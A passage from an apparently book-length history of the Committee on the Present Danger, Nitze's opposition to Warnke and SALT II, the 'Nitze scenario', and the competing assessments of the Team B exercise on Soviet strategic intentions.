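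Nitze connected the two campaigns, since he had drafted NSC-68, the secret 1950 policy paper whose call for rearmament Conant's group supported. But Truman was ready to order that build-up when the first committee began promoting it, while the founders of the 1976 committee wanted to change a president's policy. The Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records*, the archive's guide to the later group's papers, finds no organisational continuity between the two committees. It names the Citizens Committee for Peace with Freedom in Vietnam, which had supported the war in the 1960s, as a closer model. That group's director, Charles Tyroler, took the same job at the new Committee.

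Many of the Democrats came from the Coalition for a Democratic Majority, which allies of Senator Henry Jackson had formed in 1972 to pull their party back towards a hard line on the Soviet Union. Rostow led its foreign policy task force and published an attack on détente in 1974. Thirteen of the task force's 18 members later joined the Committee, according to a hostile profile, the International Relations Center's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989).

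In October 1975 Rostow, Nitze and about six other former officials discussed reviving the old name. They began organising at the Metropolitan Club in Washington in March 1976 and held a formal founding meeting on 19 October, but went public only after the presidential election. The founders were drafting their first statement by December 1975, and Team B first met in August 1976, so the dates don't support the International Relations Center's claim that the Committee grew out of Team B. More likely, the same circle of people pursued both projects at once.

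In "Common Sense and the Common Danger", a statement released nine days after Carter's victory, the Committee said that the main threat to the country was a "Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup". Nelson (1976), covering the press conference for the Associated Press, quotes Rostow as saying that Soviet pressure would sooner or later cause a panic that could lead to war. The Committee wanted higher defence spending but named no figure. David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defence, thought an increase of 2 to 4 per cent above inflation would be enough, but Nitze thought the country needed more.

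Carter had promised to cut $5 billion to $7 billion from the defence budget. Rostow told reporters that this was compatible with the Committee's proposals, since Carter meant to cut only waste. Nitze was still one of Carter's advisers, and several founders hoped for jobs in his administration.

### Members, staff and money

The Committee admitted members only by invitation and invited mostly public figures. The founding members included Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson; two former Treasury secretaries, John Connally and Douglas Dillon; and Generals Matthew Ridgway and Lyman Lemnitzer. Lane Kirkland of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, and the teachers' union leader Albert Shanker also joined, as did writers and academics, among them the novelist Saul Bellow and the sociologist Nathan Glazer. Foy Kohler and William Van Cleave, who worked with Nitze on Team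 B, were founding members too, and Richard Pipes later sat on the executive committee.

The physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner gave the Committee some of the scientific prestige that had favoured the other side in the missile-defence fight of 1969. William Colby was a more surprising founding member, because as director of the CIA he had resisted the outside review that became Team B. Members therefore did not have to hold a low opinion of the official estimates. Gupta emphasises the number of Democrats in the group, which made it hard for Carter to treat it as a Republican front.

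Three men did most of the work. Rostow chaired the executive committee and was the Committee's chief public advocate. Nitze, as chairman of policy studies, analysed the treaty. Tyroler managed the Committee's daily business, and his office became its headquarters.

When the Committee launched, its treasurer, Charls Walker, said it had raised about $75,000 from 40 contributors, many of them its own leaders. According to the International Relations Center, Packard gave the start-up grant. The Center puts the Committee's 1984 budget at $300,000 from 1,100 contributors, with a limit of $10,000 a year from any one source. It also reports that two foundations and a family trust associated with Richard Scaife, an heir to the Mellon oil and banking fortune, had given a total of $300,000 by 1981. These figures conflict if the limit always applied, because three donors giving $10,000 a year from 1976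 could have contributed only $180,000 by then. Either the limit came later, the Committee made exceptions, or the reported total is too high.

### The fight over Warnke

Nitze's chances of a job under Carter had fallen months before the launch. Carter met Nitze and other advisers at his mother's house in Plains, Georgia, on 26 July 1976. Nitze told him that by the mid-1980s a Soviet first strike would leave the United States able to kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population in return. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, soon to be Carter's secretaries of state and defence, replied that Nitze had assumed the worst case and relied on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence. *The Nitze Scenario* reports that Brown later suggested Nitze for a new senior post at the Pentagon, and that Carter refused because of the meeting in Plains.

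The Committee's members proposed 53 people, by Gupta's count, for foreign policy and defence posts, and Carter appointed none of them. He then nominated Paul Warnke to direct the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and lead the American delegation at SALT. Warnke had also spoken at Plains, where he said that the nuclear balance was not too bad and that a permanent SALT agreement was the best way to keep it that way. Nitze had written his January 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs* on strategic stability partly because he disliked Warnke's "Apes on a Treadmill".

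Before the hearings, the Coalition for a Democratic Majority prepared an unsigned memorandum, circulated in Washington, that accused Warnke of wanting to abandon unilaterally every American weapon under negotiation at SALT. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of the hearings, *Nomination of Paul C. Warnke* (1977), Senator John Danforth said that the vote on Warnke would foreshadow the vote on any treaty he negotiated, and that senators were "really voting for a philosophy even more than for an individual".

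Nitze testified on 9 February, in his own name and not the Committee's. He began by reading out a letter he had sent two days earlier. He wrote that Warnke relied on the threat of first use of nuclear weapons to protect Europe and Japan, yet that he also favoured cuts in the conventional forces that might make first use unnecessary and in the improved nuclear forces that might stop it from escalating. Warnke replied in writing that Nitze had failed to understand his position.

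Nitze then went beyond the letter and questioned Warnke's honesty. The previous day Warnke had told the senators that the United States should not concede nuclear superiority to the Soviet Union, in reality or in appearance. Nitze said this contradicted everything Warnke had argued since 1969. He called the unsigned memorandum fair, but conceded that it was imprecise on its central charge, because Warnke could truthfully say that he had never proposed scrapping existing weapons and had only opposed almost every improvement to them. In a later appearance, Nitze answered a senator's question in a way that implied he considered himself a "better American" than Warnke. He afterwards blamed a misunderstanding, but the exchange attracted more attention than anything he said about strategy.

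The argument became much cruder outside the hearing room. In her column *Paul Warnke Nomination*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote that the United States had frozen its missile force during the SALT I talks while the Soviet Union built up its lead in launchers. She argued that anyone who still believed in reciprocal restraint lacked either intelligence or knowledge of history. The Soviet lead in launchers was real, but the United States had begun fitting MIRVs to its missiles during the same talks.

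On 9 March the Senate confirmed Warnke as director of the agency by 70 votes to 29, and as chief negotiator by only 58 to 40. The Committee had lost, but a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. If Danforth was right about what the vote meant, opponents already had six more votes than they needed to block a treaty that had not yet been negotiated.

### The meeting with Carter and the Nitze scenario

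A week after the vote, Nitze wrote to Carter to argue that cutting the number of launchers would make nuclear war more likely unless the Soviets also gave up much of their throw-weight. If both countries cut launchers but the Soviets kept their largest missiles, the Soviets would have nearly as many warheads to use against fewer American silos. Carter read the letter but did not answer it. On 30 June he cancelled the B-1 bomber, one of the programmes Nitze most wanted.

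Carter met Nitze, Rostow and other members of the Committee at the White House on 4 August 1977, hoping to win their support or at least soften their criticism. In his diary he called the meeting unpleasant and complained that they had implied the country was "on the verge of catastrophe". He had asked them to consider that the Soviets might want permanent peace rather than a suicidal nuclear war. They rejected this choice because they thought Soviet leaders might see a third possibility, in which nuclear war was neither suicidal nor even necessary.

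Officials came to call this possibility the Nitze scenario. In it, the Soviet Union fires some of its missiles at the Minuteman silos and spares American cities. The president can still strike back with submarines and bombers, but mainly against Soviet cities, whose people have already gone to shelters or the countryside. The Soviets still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in reply, so the president gives in. Nitze worried less about the attack itself than about how leaders would behave if they knew it could work. In a crisis over Berlin or the Persian Gulf, Soviet leaders would then press harder and an American president would retreat, without either side firing anything.

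Later in August, Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, argued over the details with Nitze and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, another Committee member. Nitze held that a war killing 100 million Soviets and 70 million Americans was distinctly different from one with the numbers reversed, and that American leaders would act differently in the two cases. Brown told Carter that he disagreed, partly because nobody could estimate deaths on that scale accurately enough to tell the cases apart. The two groups agreed to compare calculations of whether the United States or the Soviet Union would have more weapons left after a long exchange.

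McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, told Brzezinski in September 1978 that the scenarios were "highly implausible" but that the vulnerability of Minuteman was real. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that spare missiles bring political gains only if the war stays limited to military targets, and a Soviet leader could not count on that. Nitze in effect replied that his critics were mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. The scenario therefore depended, as Team B's report had, on a claim about Soviet beliefs that counting missiles could not confirm.

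Even so, the scenario changed what the administration worked on. Brzezinski and his military assistant, William Odom, called it "Paul Nitze's scenario" in 1978, and they developed limited nuclear options partly so that a president would never face the choice it described. Nitze did not know about this work. The officials who took his problem most seriously still thought that SALT II would help, by allowing time for new weapons and for deeper cuts in a later treaty. Nitze expected Congress to relax once it had a treaty and to stop paying for the weapons.

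### How the Committee made its case

The Committee campaigned mainly through pamphlets. The second, *What Is the Soviet Union Up To?*, came out in April 1977, and *Committee on the Present Danger*, a page on the critical online directory Powerbase, names Pipes as its author. Pipes had chaired Team B, and the pamphlet gave him an unclassified outlet four months after his panel had discussed finding one. Other pamphlets were more technical. The staff worked for over a year on *Is America Becoming Number 2?*, which compared the two countries' forces and appeared in October 1978. In March 1979 the Committee published a rebuttal of the State Department's booklet in favour of the treaty. None of the reports had a bibliography. In each one, the Committee told readers that they could consult the research material at its office, which few people outside Washington could easily do.

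Members also testified before Congress. Rostow spoke for the Committee to the Senate Budget Committee on 1 March 1978, and the Journal of Civil Defense (1978) printed extracts. He compared the government's mood to that of the 1930s, when Britain and the United States hesitated until it was too late to prevent a war. He said the success of a policy is measured by "catastrophes which do not happen". This standard was convenient for an advocate of higher spending, who could cite war as proof that the budget had been too small and peace as proof that it had worked.

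The Committee commissioned a national opinion poll on SALT II and published the results as a pamphlet on 15 March 1979. Specialists had conducted almost all of the earlier debates about throw-weight, and the poll let the Committee tell senators that voters shared its doubts. The poll was weak evidence about public opinion, since a group that pays for a poll can choose the questions.

Tyroler claimed a mailing list of 14,000, including 900 journalists, and the Committee briefed the press, military associations and women's organisations. The most contentious briefing was Nitze's on 1 November 1977. Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and supported arms control, describes it in FAS's *SALT Debate in Transition* (1978). Along with his criticisms, Nitze handed out seven pages on the state of the negotiations, the most detailed account yet released. Stone considered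 this sabotage and telephoned the *Washington Post* to complain. An editor there had just told the reporter that Nitze's opposition to SALT was "not news", and she was about to drop the story. Stone's complaint persuaded her to write it, and the *Post* ran it under a headline about a critic revealing details of the talks.

Senator George McGovern called Nitze reckless, and Vance said that precise numbers from the talks were obviously classified. Nitze replied that he had seen no classified papers from the current phase and that officials had already briefed people outside the government on the same facts. Stone had lost interest in the matter long before this answer reached him, and he does not show that Nitze broke any rule. Stone had also written to the Committee's members to ask whether they approved. General Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned to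 say he had asked the Committee months before to drop his name.

Unlike most critics of a government, Nitze also had security clearances, which he kept because he did contract work for the CIA and the Defense Department. In November 1978 Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, invited him to a discussion of how to verify arms agreements, where every guest was cleared for some of the most sensitive intelligence. On 5 December Nitze attacked the coming treaty in a speech in Chicago. Two days later he met Turner again and discussed the difference between a violation and non-compliance. Carter's officials hoped that consulting Nitze would win him over, but it mostly helped him keep his information current.

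### Allies and opponents

The Committee had no mass membership, so it depended on groups that did. Soon after Carter took office, its members joined conservative organisations in an Emergency Coalition Against Unilateral Disarmament, which worked from the Committee's office. Gupta describes an exchange in which the Committee supplied expertise and access to officials, while groups such as the American Conservative Union supplied local organisers and raised money by post. Ronald Reagan, who became a member in 1979, took the argument to another large audience through his radio talks, and in 1978 he titled four of them "Rostow I" to "Rostow IV".

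A separate lobby, the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, brought together retired officers and defence contractors and claimed 191 members of Congress as members. The coalition's parent body, the American Security Council, and two other groups, the American Conservative Union and the Conservative Caucus, together spent almost $4 million against SALT II, according to the International Relations Center. Members of the Committee belonged to all three organisations, but the money did not come from the Committee, whose budget was probably a small fraction of that sum.

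The treaty's supporters had nothing comparable. The American Committee on East-West Accord, whose members included the diplomat George Kennan, promoted better relations and trade with Moscow. Its director, Carl Marcy, a former chief of staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the senators about Warnke's nomination and later denounced Nitze's disclosures in the *New York Times*. The Coalition for a New Foreign and Military Policy had a projected budget of $143,680 for 1978, of which only $28,000 was for organising around the country. These figures come from *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 3*, an attack on the coalition by the conservative Heritage Foundation, which had no reason to understate the coalition's resources. Besides SALT II, the coalition campaigned for aid to Indochina, the withdrawal of troops from South Korea and the transfer of military money to social programmes.

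The comparison leaves out the administration, which had its own booklets, speakers and access to the press. But officials had to defend an unfinished treaty whose terms were secret, while critics could attack each provision as it leaked. When Stone interviewed sympathetic Senate aides in October 1977, he found that few had prepared any arguments. Officials had no organised defence even of the terms that newspapers had already printed. A friend at the State Department told Stone that secrecy rules ruled out giving him material for a newsletter that would have helped the administration's case.

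The supporters also disagreed about the treaty's value. Stone feared that Carter would have to support the MX, a new mobile missile that would cost about $40 billion, to win conservative votes, and that the arms race might be worse with the treaty than without it. When he raised this at the State Department, an official warned him that the treaty would surely fail if FAS sided with the conservatives.

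### The 1979 hearings

By the spring of 1979 the Committee's objections had reached the general press. In May *Newsweek* presented the debate as a contest between Nitze and Warnke, who had by then left the government. Lindsay (1979), in *Two Views on SALT*, interviewed them separately. Warnke argued that there would be an incentive to strike first without the treaty, while Nitze was arguing that the treaty would create that incentive.

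He had set out the details in his Chicago speech. The treaty would expire in 1985, when he expected the balance to be at its worst for the United States. It let the Soviets keep about 300 very large missiles of a type the Americans did not have. Each side could have 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs, but the United States could field only 550 because the MX would not be ready in time. He estimated that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union could destroy 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles using a third of its own MIRVed ones.

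Vance tried to persuade Nitze on 5 June, less than two weeks before Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna. He asked whether it would not help to limit the SS-18 missile to ten warheads, since it could otherwise carry more. Nitze answered that the Soviets probably would not load more than ten before 1985 anyway. Vance told Nitze that he was one of the few opponents who understood the treaty.

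The Senate took up the treaty that summer. Gupta reports that during the hearings the Committee's leaders testified more than 15 times before the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees, took part in almost 500 broadcasts, debates and briefings, and distributed nearly 200,000 pamphlets. These totals don't show how many senators changed their minds. The senators also heard from people with at least as much standing. One volume of the record, the U.S. Senate's *SALT II Treaty*, includes statements by Henry Kissinger and John McCloy, an adviser to presidents since the 1940s.

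Time's *Arms and the Man*, a later profile of Nitze, concludes that he did more than any other individual to block ratification. Nitze said he had only wanted a "dialogue on the pros and cons of the treaty", but his actions in 1979 make that hard to believe. On 20 July he told an audience in California that the Senate should not ratify the treaty, and in September he began writing to senators whose votes might decide the outcome.

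On 24 September Nitze sent a letter to Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, with a copy to Jacob Javits, a Republican. Brown had testified that the two sides were in essential equivalence, so neither had a reason to strike first. Nitze replied that in a Soviet first strike the United States would lose about 90 per cent of its land-based missiles, 35 per cent of its submarine missiles and half its bombers. The Soviets would use about 35 per cent of their land-based warheads, less than 20 per cent of their submarine missiles and no bombers. By the same figures, about two-thirds of America's submarine missiles and half its bombers would survive, more than enough to destroy Soviet cities. Nitze's case therefore depended on the belief that a president would not dare to use them.

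He told Javits that Zumwalt and General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs at SALT, had found the letter consistent with years of secret war-planning calculations. Senators could not check this, because the military did not let members of Congress see the American nuclear war plan or its estimate of the Soviet one. Nitze himself had not seen the latest versions. In November the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

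## The case that the outsiders corrected a real failure

Team B's defenders believe that official analysts misread the Soviet Union in the same direction for more than a decade, and that outsiders had to show them why. Richard Pipes, Paul Nitze and two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee made this case in the 1970s, and researchers at the National Institute for Public Policy still make it. They care more about whether the panel found a real flaw in the agencies' reasoning than about whether it was balanced.

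### From missing motives to American ones

The argument starts with American intelligence's reliance on satellites and listening devices, since human sources in the Soviet Union were scarce and might be part of a deception. The devices recorded a great deal about Soviet weapons but very little about their purpose. Team B thought the agencies had written more about each Soviet intercontinental missile than about why Moscow wanted such a force.

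Analysts cannot forecast the size of a missile force without assuming some purpose for it. Soviet leaders who only want to deter an attack will stop building once enough missiles would survive one, while leaders who want to win a war will keep building. Team B argued that analysts who don't choose such an assumption openly will make one without noticing, and will usually borrow it from their own society. This was how it explained mirror-imaging, which it called "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the agencies' mistakes about Soviet aims.

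The panel traced the borrowed assumptions to American history. It argued that Americans, as a commercial people, think of peace as normal and expect both parties to profit from a bargain, and that they had little practice in living with danger because no enemy could reach their country until the late 1950s. According to Team B, the estimators had therefore assumed that Soviet leaders mostly reacted to Washington, would relax once they had caught up, and would rather spend money on consumers than on arms.

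Team B reversed each of these assumptions. It argued that Russia had probably invaded its neighbours more often than they had invaded it. In its view, Soviet leaders had won and kept power by force, and they did not want to raise living standards because a comfortable population would be hard to mobilise for war. They had been cautious in crises only because they were weaker, so they would take more risks as they grew stronger. They also had a wider idea of strategy, in which cutting off Western oil might matter as much as a new missile. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Pipes said that the Soviet pursuit of global hegemony by all such means was the main theme of everything he had written on the country.

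Some of the panel's evidence could support either side. When relations with China collapsed in the 1960s, Moscow built a large new force in the Far East instead of moving troops there from eastern Europe. Team B took this as proof that the Soviets let nobody deflect their long-term plans. But Moscow was also responding to a newly hostile neighbour, and the estimators had said it tended to react to threats.

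Finally, the agencies' analysts assessed each Soviet programme separately and often had a fair reason to discount it. Shelters could not save most of the population, for example, and the SS-20 lacked intercontinental range. Team B replied that the SS-20 shared two stages and its ground equipment with the intercontinental SS-16, so the Soviets could quickly give it intercontinental range by adding a third stage. Team B considered this possibility alongside shelters, hardened command posts, anti-satellite tests and research on missile defence, and concluded that the Soviets were preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war.

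Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. If each of ten programmes is twice as likely with a Soviet plan to win a war as without one, together they favour the plan by about a thousand to one, but only if each is independent of the others. A powerful arms industry that got most of what it asked for would also produce all ten. The estimators had suggested something like this in their 1973 estimate, where they attributed the build-up partly to competing demands from the party, the military and the weapons ministries. The agencies should have considered the programmes together, as Team B argued, but the combined evidence was less conclusive than Team B believed.

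The panel also suspected that some drafters had played down the build-up because they knew it could harm détente and the SALT talks, though it did not accuse them of doing so under orders.

### The record of the estimates

In the annex to its report, Team B went through the NIEs on Soviet strategic forces from 1962 to 1975 and compared what the estimators had written about Soviet aims with what the Soviets were building.

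| Estimate | What the estimators wrote about Soviet aims | What Team B set against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Moscow does not aim to match American numbers | A third generation of missiles was already in flight tests, and a new missile submarine was under construction |
| 1965 | Soviet planners may have no clear goals yet for 1970–75 | In a footnote the next year, the Air Force said Moscow was determined to end its inferiority |
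| 1967 | Moscow wants to narrow the American lead | The number of working Soviet launchers had tripled in two years |
| 1970–71 | Moscow wants rough parity and has nearly reached it | The build-up continued |
| 1972 | The SALT agreements give Moscow reasons for restraint | The Soviets had planned their next family of missiles long before they signed |
| 1973 | The effort goes beyond keeping up, but fear of falling behind helps to explain it | The new missiles had more throw-weight and could threaten American silos |
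| 1975 | Moscow may want some form of superiority but cannot escape devastating retaliation | The estimators still judged Soviet forces by the American standard of assured destruction |

The estimators repeatedly raised their estimate of how far Soviet ambitions extended, usually after the Soviets had already gone that far. Their explanation of Soviet behavior changed much less, and until the mid-1970s they described a country that wanted a secure deterrent and would probably welcome a treaty. Team B cited the Air Force's dissenting footnote to argue that the error was visible without hindsight, since the Air Force had drawn a more alarming conclusion from the same evidence at the time. This is a good but incomplete reply, because a military service that always expects more from the enemy will be right whenever the enemy builds more, and Team B did not count the times the dissenters were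 wrong.

Starting in 1962 also helped the panel's case, because it left out the "missile gap", the Soviet lead that officials had wrongly predicted in the late 1950s. Having recently overestimated the Soviets, analysts may have overcorrected in the 1960s, which would help explain their low forecasts without any mirror-imaging. Team B also accused the 1965 estimators of contradicting themselves by writing that American missiles spurred the Soviets to build and that fear of an arms race held them back, but a government could easily feel both pressures.

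Even so, the annex contains the best evidence for the defenders' case. In 1964 the estimators misjudged whether Moscow would try to match the United States, and they were slow to ask what else they might have misunderstood. The annex is much weaker evidence of what the Soviets wanted.

### Pipes on winning a nuclear war

Pipes looked for that proof in Soviet military writing. In July 1977 he published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in the magazine *Commentary*. The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977), a report on a dinner talk he gave that October, describes the article as controversial. Pipes (1986) set out the reasoning at length in *Team B*.

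Pipes began with the American scientists who had designed the bomb. They concluded that a weapon so destructive, and so hard to defend against, could have no rational use except to deter. By the 1960s this was government policy. Robert McNamara wanted a force that could absorb a surprise attack and still kill between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and destroy at least half of Soviet industry. He regarded anything more as redundant. According to Pipes, the scientists thought of this doctrine almost as a law of physics, which the Soviets would have to accept sooner or later.

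In journals such as *Military Thought*, however, Soviet officers told each other that nuclear missiles had become the decisive weapons of war, because a pre-emptive strike could achieve at once what had previously taken armies a long series of victories. Pipes trusted these journals because strict censorship gave every article an official character. He also thought Soviet deployments matched this doctrine. The new missiles were accurate and had a large throw-weight, and Moscow was investing in air defence, civil defence and a missile-defence system around the capital, whereas a government that accepted mutual assured destruction would have left its people exposed.

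Pipes's supporters had little evidence of how Soviet leaders had adopted the doctrine. *An Impossible Dream*, in The Harvard Crimson, says that committees of politicians, officers and scientists had settled the matter by 1959, but concedes that outsiders know little about their discussions. Team B thought the argument had lasted until at least the mid-1960s and that Khrushchev had leaned towards the Western view for a time.

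Pipes took warlike statements to Soviet officers as sincere and conciliatory statements to foreigners as deception, so almost nothing a Soviet official said could count against his theory. Soviet military journals may also have revealed less than he believed. In 1982 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, said that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved to be impeached. Pipes welcomed this as a sign that Washington had finally given up mutual assured destruction, but it could equally show that people responsible for armed forces talk about prevailing whether or not they expect to.

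Pipes's critics often attacked a cruder claim than the one he made. In March 1979 George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote that Pipes was suggesting the Soviet Union might be planning a war. Pipes replied that Soviet leaders did not want war and hoped to reach their goals without one. Others simply insulted him. *Reagan's Dr. Strange Love* (Washington Monthly, 1981) quotes the diplomat Averell Harriman calling him "nothing but a damn fool", which did not address his reading of the journals.

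Pipes believed that the Carter administration had proved him right. He told the Boston public broadcaster WGBH that a panel appointed by Zbigniew Brzezinski had reached much the same conclusions as Team B within a couple of years, and that Carter had then issued PD-59, a directive on nuclear war planning. This supports the more modest part of his thesis, that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war if one came. But interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* suggest that the Soviets did not think they could win it.

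### Nitze's chain of premises

Nitze had already applied a similar view of Soviet thinking to how governments behave in a crisis. In a January 1976 *Foreign Affairs* article, which *The Nitze Scenario* quotes at length, he contrasted Americans, who had spent 30 years trying to keep nuclear war unthinkable, with Soviet leaders who had "meticulously planned civil defense". In the early 1960s the United States had chosen to improve its missiles instead of adding many more, and had hoped that the Soviets would catch up "and stop there". Nitze admitted that Soviet actions since then might have been aimed at either parity or superiority. But the article included charts in which his former assistant T. K. Jones predicted an immense Soviet lead in throw-weight within a decade.

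The scenario that officials later named after him has seven steps:

1. The Soviet Union can destroy most American land-based missiles with only part of its own force.
2. It can spare American cities while doing so, and most Americans survive.
3. The remaining American submarines and bombers can do little except destroy Soviet cities.
4. Evacuation and shelters would keep Soviet deaths low.
5. The Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return.
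6. A president who understood all this would give in.
7. Soviet leaders know it in advance, so they take greater risks in places such as the Middle East, and the United States backs down without a war.

The scenario depends above all on the president giving in, and on Soviet leaders being confident that he would. A person could accept all its claims about missiles, shelters and numbers and still expect deterrence to hold. Nitze himself told an audience at Yale in September 1978 that the United States would still have a secure force able to strike Soviet cities. He argued that no president would use it, because killing the people of those cities would be genocide and would bring the same fate on American cities. But a Soviet leader who saw even one chance in five of retaliation would be risking tens of millions of lives. Nitze had discussed two cases with Carter's defence secretary, Harold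 Brown, in 1977, and 70 million Soviet people would have died even in the case less deadly for their country.

Brown replied that such catastrophes were hard to tell apart and that the estimates were too uncertain. This weakens the claim that a favourable ratio of deaths would embolden Moscow, but it does not fully answer Nitze's point that the president might still hesitate to attack Soviet cities while American cities were intact.

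McGeorge Bundy conceded more about the weapons than about the politics. In his 1978 letter to Brzezinski, he called Nitze's scenarios implausible, but he also wrote that within five years Minuteman, though "not about to become worthless", would no longer be the secure retaliatory force its designers had intended. Bundy later coined the term "existential deterrence". Time's *Rethinking The Red Menace* explains it as the idea that in a real crisis the exact numbers matter much less than the fact that both sides have nuclear weapons.

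Nitze and Bundy both advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but drew opposite lessons from it. Nitze thought the Soviets had backed down because the United States was stronger, and that the Americans would have to back down next time if the balance were reversed. Bundy thought numbers counted for little, which implied that a Soviet lead would not force the Americans to back down. The crisis could not settle who was right, because the United States had both nuclear superiority and much stronger conventional forces around Cuba.

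By 1981 Americans were warning of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when their missiles would be exposed to a first strike. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, published that year in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pointed out that nobody could cite a Soviet authority for the idea. This should have troubled Pipes as well, because he had told Americans to take Soviet strategists at their word. By that standard, Nitze needed to cite Soviet writers saying that an American president would give in.

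### Two senators defend a one-sided panel

Nitze's scenario went well beyond what Team B had written, and people could defend the panel without accepting it. Senators Daniel Patrick Moynihan (Democrat, New York) and Malcolm Wallop (Republican, Wyoming) defended the exercise in separate statements attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report of February 1978. The committee's majority had complained that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one part of the range of opinion.

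Moynihan answered that the panel was meant to be one-sided, because large organisations settle into comfortable lines of argument and a panel chosen to reflect every view would probably do the same. He thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the estimators, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have called for analysts who had doubted the missile gap. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased, especially the officials it criticises. He noted that the panel's views had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year.

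The missile-gap example shows that either side could use this principle, which is its main attraction. But somebody must decide which way the official view is wrong before they can choose the right challengers. Moynihan wrote that the main purpose of the experiment was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, but Team B's formal task was to see whether a good case could be made that those estimates were misleading.

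Wallop objected to the committee's refusal to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought it "logically impossible" to judge the quality of opposing arguments without considering their substance, because estimates should be judged mainly on their accuracy. He wrote that the NIEs had failed by this standard for ten years in a row, while the dissenters who saw more clearly had been confined to "little footnotes". He wanted several teams of analysts, each making the best case it could from the evidence, and no more machinery for producing consensus.

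Wallop was surely right that a fair procedure can produce a bad estimate. But a president has to act before anyone knows which estimate is accurate, so he can only judge the evidence and how the analysts handled it. Wallop's proposal for several teams would have helped a president do that. In 1976 only one outside team examined Soviet objectives, and nobody asked a second team to argue that the agencies had exaggerated them.

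### A red team for every treaty

People still make this argument. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* reprinted extracts from the panel's report, with an introduction claiming that official assessments had become "divorced from reality" and that some of the same errors still distort American views of the country's adversaries. The reprint omits Team B's statement that its members had been picked for their more sombre view of the Soviet threat, but keeps the next sentence, which begins with "However" and says that the team tried to be objective. Moynihan's version of the case is stronger because he openly defended the choice of members.

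Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, published by the same institute, extends the charge of mirror-imaging to a century of arms control. In 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive an arms race. Kosygin replied that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones immoral. Dodge argues that American officials nevertheless went into SALT expecting to educate the Soviets, and notes that after the ABM Treaty the Soviet strategic arsenal grew from about 2,500 warheads in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s.

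These figures count against the hope that giving up defences would remove the reason to build more offensive weapons. But they are poor evidence that Moscow exploited a trusting opponent, because SALT I did not limit warheads and the United States was adding them too.

Dodge proposes that a red team advise every American arms-control negotiation. The team would start with the other government's political goals, before anyone discussed the technical details of weapons. It would watch for five recurring mistakes, including assuming that an opponent thinks as Americans do, will copy American restraint and will keep its promises. All five lead Washington to expect too much goodwill from other countries. A team with that list might well have caught the mistake of 1964, but it would have had no instruction to look for one like the missile gap.

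## The case that the exercise served a political purpose

Team B was instructed to look for one kind of mistake, which made it unlikely to report the opposite kind, and its harshest critics believe that this was the purpose of the exercise. Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, made the charge in 1978. Others later made versions of it: Paul Warnke; Anne Hessing Cahn, an arms-control official under Carter; Raymond Garthoff, a Brookings Institution scholar who had served on the SALT I delegation; and the sociologist Jerry Sanders. In their view, people who had already chosen a conclusion used the appearance of expert review to impose it. Most of these critics had worked for arms control, so they were no more neutral than Pipes.

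Their case rests on the panel's instructions, its membership, the direction of its corrections and the leaks to the press. Some of this is much better evidence of a political purpose than the rest.

### Hart and the mandate

In a separate statement in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), Hart called the competition "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces bleaker. He pointed out that the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending and the prospects for arms control. From the correspondence, he concluded that some members of PFIAB, the president's advisory board, cared more about changing the estimate's conclusions than about improving its quality. He wrote that these members had called the estimates deficient because they disagreed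 with them.

That is weak evidence by itself, since anyone who thinks an estimate is wrong will want it reviewed. The mandate is stronger evidence, because the panel only had to decide whether "a good case could be made" for a greater threat. When the evidence is ambiguous, a capable advocate can make a good case for either answer, so a president learns little from a "yes" unless someone has also asked the opposite question. Team B then went beyond its mandate and reported that there was little reasonable doubt.

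Pipes replies that nobody told him what to conclude. Before he accepted the job, he asked whether the panel should judge between competing views or argue for one. Officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate, which left him free to agree with it. He also says that the panel's schedule disproves the charge that it reached its conclusions before studying the CIA's material. But he dates its first meeting to 25 August, while the CIA's minutes record one on 18 August, at which the members, who did not yet have their documents, agreed to write a "lawyer's brief".

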